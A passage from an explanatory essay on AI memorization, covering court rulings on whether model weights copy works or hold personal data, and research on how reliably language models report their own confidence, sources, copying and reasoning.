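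The same court repeated that view in July 2026 in a case against Suno, whose model generates music. The court compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also discard some information, as The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports. It found that memorization in the model infringed copyright in Germany, separately from the songs that users received.

England's High Court reached the opposite conclusion a week before the *GEMA v. OpenAI* ruling. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the photo agency Getty argued that the image generator Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" of its pictures. The judge accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could in principle be one, according to Briffa's *Practical issues flowing from Getty Images v Stability AI*. But she found that Stable Diffusion "has never consisted of or contained a copy" of Getty's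 works, as quoted in Sidley's *The UK's First Copyright vs. AI Decision*. Getty's appeal was due before the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

Both courts could be right about the facts before them. The former head of Stability AI once said that the company had compressed 2 billion images into a file of 2 to 4 gigabytes. That leaves 1 or 2 bytes per image, far too little to store a typical picture. This average doesn't prove that the company's model, Stable Diffusion, contains no images, and researchers have extracted a few from it. Song lyrics are short and appear on hundreds of websites, so a language model is much more likely to memorize them than an image model is to memorize a typical picture. The courts disagree more deeply about whether the weights can count as a copy when they hold a work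 only as learned numbers.

The European Union's highest court may soon give some guidance on model outputs. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that in November 2026 one of the court's advisers suggested Google could be liable when its Gemini model's replies infringe copyright. Such opinions don't bind the court.

### Do the weights contain personal data?

If a model's weights contain someone's personal data, European data protection law may also give that person a right to see it, correct it or have the company erase it.

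In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper that language models store no personal data. It reasoned that a model breaks text into tokens and keeps only mathematical relationships between them, so the weights contain no information about an identifiable person. On this view, people could still exercise their rights over what a chatbot receives and produces, but not over the model itself.

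The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the data protection authorities of all EU countries, took a more cautious position in December 2024. In its opinion, a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, and authorities must assess each model individually. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data from it, or get such data through ordinary queries, using means they are reasonably likely to use.

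The Board's approach fits the evidence better. Hamburg's argument from tokens would apply equally to *Harry Potter*, which can be extracted from Llama nearly intact. Like Lemley and Cooper's test, the Board's depends on how easily the information can be extracted, but it is stricter. A one-in-a-thousand chance of extracting a novel might not be enough to make the model a copy of it, but the same chance of extracting a patient's diagnosis would be hard to call insignificant.

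Neither test fits Holmen's complaint very well. ChatGPT's weights may never have stored the claim that he was a murderer. The model could have learned about his town and his children in training and made up the rest as it wrote, much as DeepSeek-V3 gave a different wrong birthday each time someone asked. In that case, OpenAI would have no false record to find and delete. noyb instead relied on the rule that companies must keep the personal data they process accurate, and asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to adjust its model so that it stops producing false claims about him. By then, ChatGPT had begun to search the web when asked about people, and it no longer called Holmen a murderer. noyb was concerned that the model might still contain the false information, which nobody outside OpenAI could check.

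## Can a model report truthfully what it remembers?

People outside OpenAI can't search ChatGPT's weights for a false claim about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, but they can ask ChatGPT what it remembers about him. The reply would be a self-report, which is a statement by a person or model about its own knowledge, sources or internal processes. How much to trust it depends on the question. A model might judge fairly well how likely its answer is to be right, but be unable to say where it learned the answer, whether it copied the wording or how it worked it out. People, too, answer some of these questions better than others.

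### How sure are you?

Much of what psychologists know about confidence in memory comes from eyewitnesses to crimes. In 2017 John Wixted and Gary Wells argued that a witness who confidently picks the suspect out of a lineup is usually right, if the police run the lineup properly. *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration* lists their conditions. The lineup must be fair and contain only one suspect, the instructions mustn't push the witness toward anyone, the officer in charge mustn't know who the suspect is, and someone must record the witness's confidence immediately. Later findings have been mixed.

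*Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field* found that confidence on a witness's first test predicted accuracy, both in a laboratory experiment and in real police lineups. People who had seen the culprit under poor conditions made far fewer highly confident identifications, but those they made were about as accurate as those made under better conditions. *Predicting accuracy in eyewitness showups* examined real cases in which police showed the witness a single suspect. More confident identifications tended to come with stronger evidence from other sources, though high confidence was only slightly more informative than moderate confidence.

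A witness's confidence is a poorer guide to accuracy after the first memory test, because an encouraging remark from an officer can make the witness surer without improving the memory. Confidence can also be misleading on the first test. Roediger and McDermott's students often said they remembered hearing "sleep", which was not on the list, and Kuhbandner's readers sometimes chose the right word when they thought they were guessing.

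To study confidence in language models, researchers often ask for a percentage with each answer. A model is well calibrated if, for instance, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. A common measure, the Brier score, counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0 and compares these outcomes with the stated probability *p*:

Brier score = average of (*p* − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence scores 0.24. A model that is right 70% of the time but always reports 100% confidence scores 0.30, which is worse even though it gets more answers right.

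Saurav Kadavath and colleagues reported an early success in 2022. They asked a model to check its own answer and measured the probability it gave to a word such as "True", as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) reports that these judgments were poor at first but improved considerably when the prompt included up to 20 examples.

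That method uses the model's probabilities, but most users see only its text, which can be much less informative. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. How widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens predicts whether its answer is correct much better than its stated confidence does.

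*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a model's stated confidence can be unreliable even when the model contains good information about its own accuracy. The model's internal activity contained a well-calibrated signal of whether its answer was right, but its stated confidence depended on a nearly unrelated pattern of activity. When the researchers read the first signal and adjusted the model so that its stated confidence matched, calibration improved substantially.

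Stronger models seem to report their confidence more accurately. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 questions, and two models got better Brier scores than the human tester. But the most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, and several scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and stating suitably low confidence.

*Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) proposes a different standard, under which an honest model should answer a question if a document in its training data contains the answer, and otherwise say that it doesn't know. Researchers can apply this standard only if they can search the training data. The standard also implies that a model ought to remember everything in that data, even a fact that appeared only once.

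Even if a model were perfectly calibrated, its confidence would indicate how likely an answer is to be right, not whether the model remembers it. A model might be confident because it inferred the answer, or because many web pages repeat the same mistake. Similarly, many people who have seen *Casablanca* would swear that someone in it says "Play it again, Sam", a line that isn't in the film.

### Where did you learn this?

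People often know a fact without remembering how they learned it. In their source-monitoring framework, Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay proposed in 1993 that memories aren't labeled with their source, so people have to infer it from what they remember. *Monitoring what is real* gives the example of someone who remembers hearing a news story but not seeing it, and so attributes it to the radio. People also judge by plausibility, which can mislead them when a source prints something out of character. *Source memory for advertisements* notes that someone may decide they must have read a claim in a left-wing newspaper because it fits the paper's politics.

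A language model has even less evidence of where it learned something. Training text is rarely labeled as training text, and it doesn't indicate how many copies the model will see. Every document adjusts the same weights, and nothing in this process corresponds to remembering a newsreader's voice.

Some documents do name a source. If a web page quotes the first line of *1984* and credits George Orwell, a model can learn who wrote the line as it learns any other fact. It could name the book correctly even if its training data included reviews of the book but not the book itself, so a correct attribution doesn't show that the model was trained on the book.

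Asking the model directly whether it was trained on *1984* isn't much better. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, points out that a model may correctly call itself a transformer without examining itself, because its developers trained it to say so. An answer about its training data could likewise come from news reports about lawsuits or from the developer's instructions.

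Models have also been bad at naming sources for what they write. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites studies from 2023 and 2024 in which models without a search tool invented 86% or more of their references in the worst cases. Even the real references often didn't match the claims.

Huang and colleagues then tried adding the labels that ordinary training leaves out. They continued training two small Qwen models on documents with the title at the end. This helped the models name the source of a passage they had memorized word for word, but they rarely learned to name the source of a fact that was worded differently. The models did better when the researchers also trained them on questions and answers that led from titles to facts and from facts to titles, which raised the share of correct citations by up to 30.2 percentage points over adding titles alone. The result fits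 the earlier experiments on invented biographies and reversed facts, in which models had trouble using a link in a form they hadn't been trained on.

The models in this test could choose only from a list of real titles, so they couldn't invent a source. They could still cite a document that supports an answer they had learned somewhere else.

A model has better information about sources in its context. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave four models a one-sentence document and a question such as "What is the capital of France?" If the document gave "Tokyo" as the answer, the models followed it, as instructed, and afterward reported that the answer came from the document. If the document was about snow, they answered "Paris" and reported that the answer came from their own knowledge.

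To find out what these reports depended on, the researchers waited until a model had answered, then removed the keys and values through which attention looks up the document, or replaced them with those for a different document. The report never changed. They then left the document alone and replaced the keys and values for the question and answer with those from a conversation that had exactly the same question and answer but a different kind of document. This time the report switched in every case. The models evidently relied on a trace left by the process of answering, rather than rereading the document to check whether it supported the answer.

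The trace may show only that a supporting document was available, since a model given the sentence "The capital of France is Paris" will report the document as its source even though it could have answered without it. The researchers also discarded runs in which the original report wasn't the expected one, so the experiment explains how models produce such reports but doesn't measure how often they are right. The trace also lasts only as long as the conversation, and a trained model keeps no keys and values from its training documents.

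### Did you copy that or compose it?

People sometimes present another person's idea as their own without realizing it, which psychologists call unconscious plagiarism or cryptomnesia. In a 1989 experiment by Alan Brown and Dana Murphy, students in groups of four took turns naming examples of a category. They then tried to recall their own examples and to think of new ones. According to a passage quoted by The Marginalian (2014), 75% of them claimed at least one example that wasn't theirs, and 70% offered at least one old example as new.

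Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018) gives a much lower figure for the same research, 3 to 9% of cases. The figures are compatible because the higher one is the share of people who plagiarized at least once, while the lower one is the share of answers that were plagiarized. If someone gives 16 answers, each with a 7% chance of being plagiarized, the chance that at least one is plagiarized is about 69%.

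The rate of plagiarism depends on the task. *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993) found substantially more plagiarism when people took turns with a computer finding words in a puzzle. *Plagiarism and unethical practices in literature* summarizes experiments in which people were more likely to claim someone else's idea after they had tried to improve it, but not after they had merely imagined it. This fits the source-monitoring framework, because working on an idea leaves memories of one's own thinking. People also make the opposite mistake and credit their own answers to a partner.

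Language models also tend to make the opposite mistake. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested six open-weight models on pairs of words. The user supplied both words in some pairs, and the model made up the second word in others. The models always recognized the words they had made up when asked right away, but when asked after a whole series of pairs, they correctly identified only 38% of their own words and 76% of the user's.

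Guessing would give 50% for both, so the models mostly tended to credit the user. The two figures average 57%. When the researchers told the models after each answer whether it was right, this tendency disappeared on average, but their accuracy stayed at about 57%. People also tend to mistake words they imagined for words they were shown, but the models had the whole conversation in their input and could in principle have looked up the answer.

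*Know Thyself?* (2025) tested whether models recognize their own writing outside the original conversation. Most models rarely said they had written a text, and when asked which of ten models had written it, they did about as well as chance.

In one experiment, Lindsey inserted an irrelevant word, such as "bread", into Claude Opus 4.1's side of a conversation and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally answered that the word was an accident. When Lindsey repeated the test but artificially added the internal activity associated with "bread" before the word appeared, the model answered that the word was intentional. Its answer evidently depended not only on whether the word made sense but also on its earlier internal activity, which is better evidence of what it intended.

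These experiments all concern words in a conversation. To report truthfully on text copied from training data, a model would have to tell recitation from ordinary writing, although it produces both by the same procedure. Zhang and colleagues built a program that detects activity associated with memorized text, so some difference does exist inside models. But as the research on confidence shows, a signal that a separate program can read doesn't necessarily affect the model's reports about itself. Until someone shows that this one does, a model's statement that a paragraph is original is very weak evidence that it is.

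### Tracing text to the training data

A better check is to search the training data. *OLMoTrace* describes a tool that does this for the OLMo models, whose training data is public. The tool's index sorts the text from every possible starting point, so it can find a phrase much as a reader finds a word in a dictionary. From a reply of about 460 tokens, it keeps the 23 matching phrases that are least likely to occur by chance, then displays up to ten training documents for each.

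In one example, OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, and the tool matched "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of Hobbit fan fiction. The match shows that the phrase isn't new, but OLMo could have learned it from many other pages. The tool's makers warn against treating a matching document as the cause of the output.

The lack of a match isn't conclusive either. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) shows that a model can complete a passage word for word even when its training data contains no exact copy, since near-copies may be enough.

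Most companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders have to test a model to find out what it was trained on. In a 2023 study, Chang and colleagues removed names from sentences in books and asked models to fill them in. They chose sentences for which people could never guess the name. The models did much better with books that appeared more often in training data. This test is more informative than asking a model whether it has read a book, though the model may have learned a famous sentence from a website that quotes it.

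Another approach, membership inference, checks whether a text is more predictable to a model than similar text it wasn't trained on. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) cites an evaluation in which most such tests did barely better than chance. Some that seemed to work had compared older texts from the training data with newer texts outside it, so they may have detected only the difference in age.

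Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, avoided this problem by repeating part of the training of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with some documents replaced, then comparing the result with the official version. A test using as few as 13 documents, each matched with a similar one the model hadn't seen, would have an 80% chance of detecting training on the collection. Results for a single document varied too much to be reliable. A publisher with a few dozen articles might therefore be able to show that a model trained on them, but a person with one web page probably couldn't. Even the publisher would need a closely similar model for comparison, which outsiders rarely have for a commercial system.

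### How did you arrive at that answer?

In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't observe the processes behind their own behavior, so they offer a plausible explanation instead. In one of their experiments, people memorized pairs of words and later named a laundry detergent. Those who had learned the pair "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide. When asked why, they hardly ever mentioned the word pair, and instead said, for example, that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it.

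Anthropic researchers found a similar mismatch in 2025 when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the approximate size of the sum, while another worked out that it had to end in 5. Combining these gave 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, in which you add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens. The model had presumably learned this explanation from people's descriptions of arithmetic.

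One false explanation doesn't show that models never have access to their own workings. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes a useful test, in which a process counts as introspection only if it gives more reliable information about the model than an outsider could get with the same effort.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict its own behavior, such as the second character of its reply to a given prompt. They also trained GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama. On new kinds of prompts, Llama was 17 percentage points better at predicting itself than GPT-4o was at predicting Llama, even though GPT-4o was generally more capable. But the ability was limited, as GPT-4o predicted its own behavior correctly only 49.4% of the time after training, up from 32.6%, and models failed on questions about longer outputs,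 such as stories.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, wanted to account for the possibility that a model might predict itself better simply because other models differ from it. They measured which of two sentences a model assigned the higher probability, then asked it which was better English. If the model could introspect, its answers should match its own probabilities more closely than they match those of a near-twin, such as the same model trained from a different random starting point. They found no such advantage among 21 open-weight models, either for grammar or for predicting the next word.

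Both results could be right, because Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves, while Song and colleagues didn't. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that newer models have some privileged access without special training, but that success on one task doesn't readily carry over to others.

The negative result matters more for memory. If a model can't report its own probabilities, asking it whether a passage is familiar can't replace measuring those probabilities.

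The best-known evidence for introspection comes from Lindsey's experiments with injected concepts. Lindsey recorded a model's internal activity after the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activity for other words to get a pattern for "bread". He then told the model that he might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activity and asked whether it detected one. The model succeeded if it reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, and then identified it correctly. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials with nothing injected, it never claimed to detect anything. Injecting a concept also didn't make the model answer yes to unrelated questions.

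The failures were sometimes odd. With "ocean" planted, the model denied detecting a thought and added that the ocean remained calm.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with two large open-weight models and 821 concepts. At the best layer for detection, Qwen3 235B detected a planted concept 53.9% of the time, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9% of trials at any layer. Almost three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people may notice that something has happened in their minds and then make up what it was. Qwen's yes answers also call for some caution, because at one setting it reported feeling as though it had hands 29% of the time.

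The models also may not be detecting the planting itself. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which an unusual prompt pushed the model toward a concept without anyone directly editing its internal activity. Four open-weight models often reported these as injections, even when explicitly told to distinguish the two. They may only be noticing that something is unusual, which would explain Lindsey's results even if models can't inspect their own states. Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used.

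Training also affects what models say about themselves. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that the base version of Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect a planted concept about 40% of the time, whether or not researchers had planted one. After chat training, the model made no false claims but missed most planted concepts. Suppressing the internal pattern associated with refusing requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, but false claims rose to 7.3%. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), models' output probabilities likewise reflected planted concepts that their answers denied, so a model's denial can be as uninformative as its claim to have detected something.

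Even a model that could describe its current activity perfectly might not be able to identify which documents had shaped its weights. Similarly, a person who understands their present thoughts well may not remember where they first heard a joke.

### Which self-reports deserve weight?

A model's stated confidence deserves the most weight, but only after someone has scored the model on questions with known answers, preferably on the same subject. If the developer provides token probabilities, they may be more informative than the percentage the model writes. Asking the same question several times can also expose guesses.

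A model's report that its answer came from a supplied document also deserves some weight. The reader can check whether the document supports the answer, and can test whether the model used the document by asking the question again without it.

When a model names a source from memory, the reader has to confirm that the source exists and contains the stated fact. Showing that the model learned the fact from that source would take access to the training data, and often an experiment as well. Asking a model whether it copied a passage adds almost nothing to a search for matching text.

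A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can be a useful hypothesis. If the explanation for rejecting a job applicant is lack of experience, an auditor can change the experience on the application and see whether the decision changes. Researchers can also compare the explanation with measurements of the model's internal activity. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) uses such measurements to train models to give more accurate explanations.

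If ChatGPT told Holmen that it had no false information about him, that would be weak evidence that it would never produce any. He would learn more by asking about himself in many different ways, with web search turned off, though even a hundred harmless answers wouldn't rule out a false one later.
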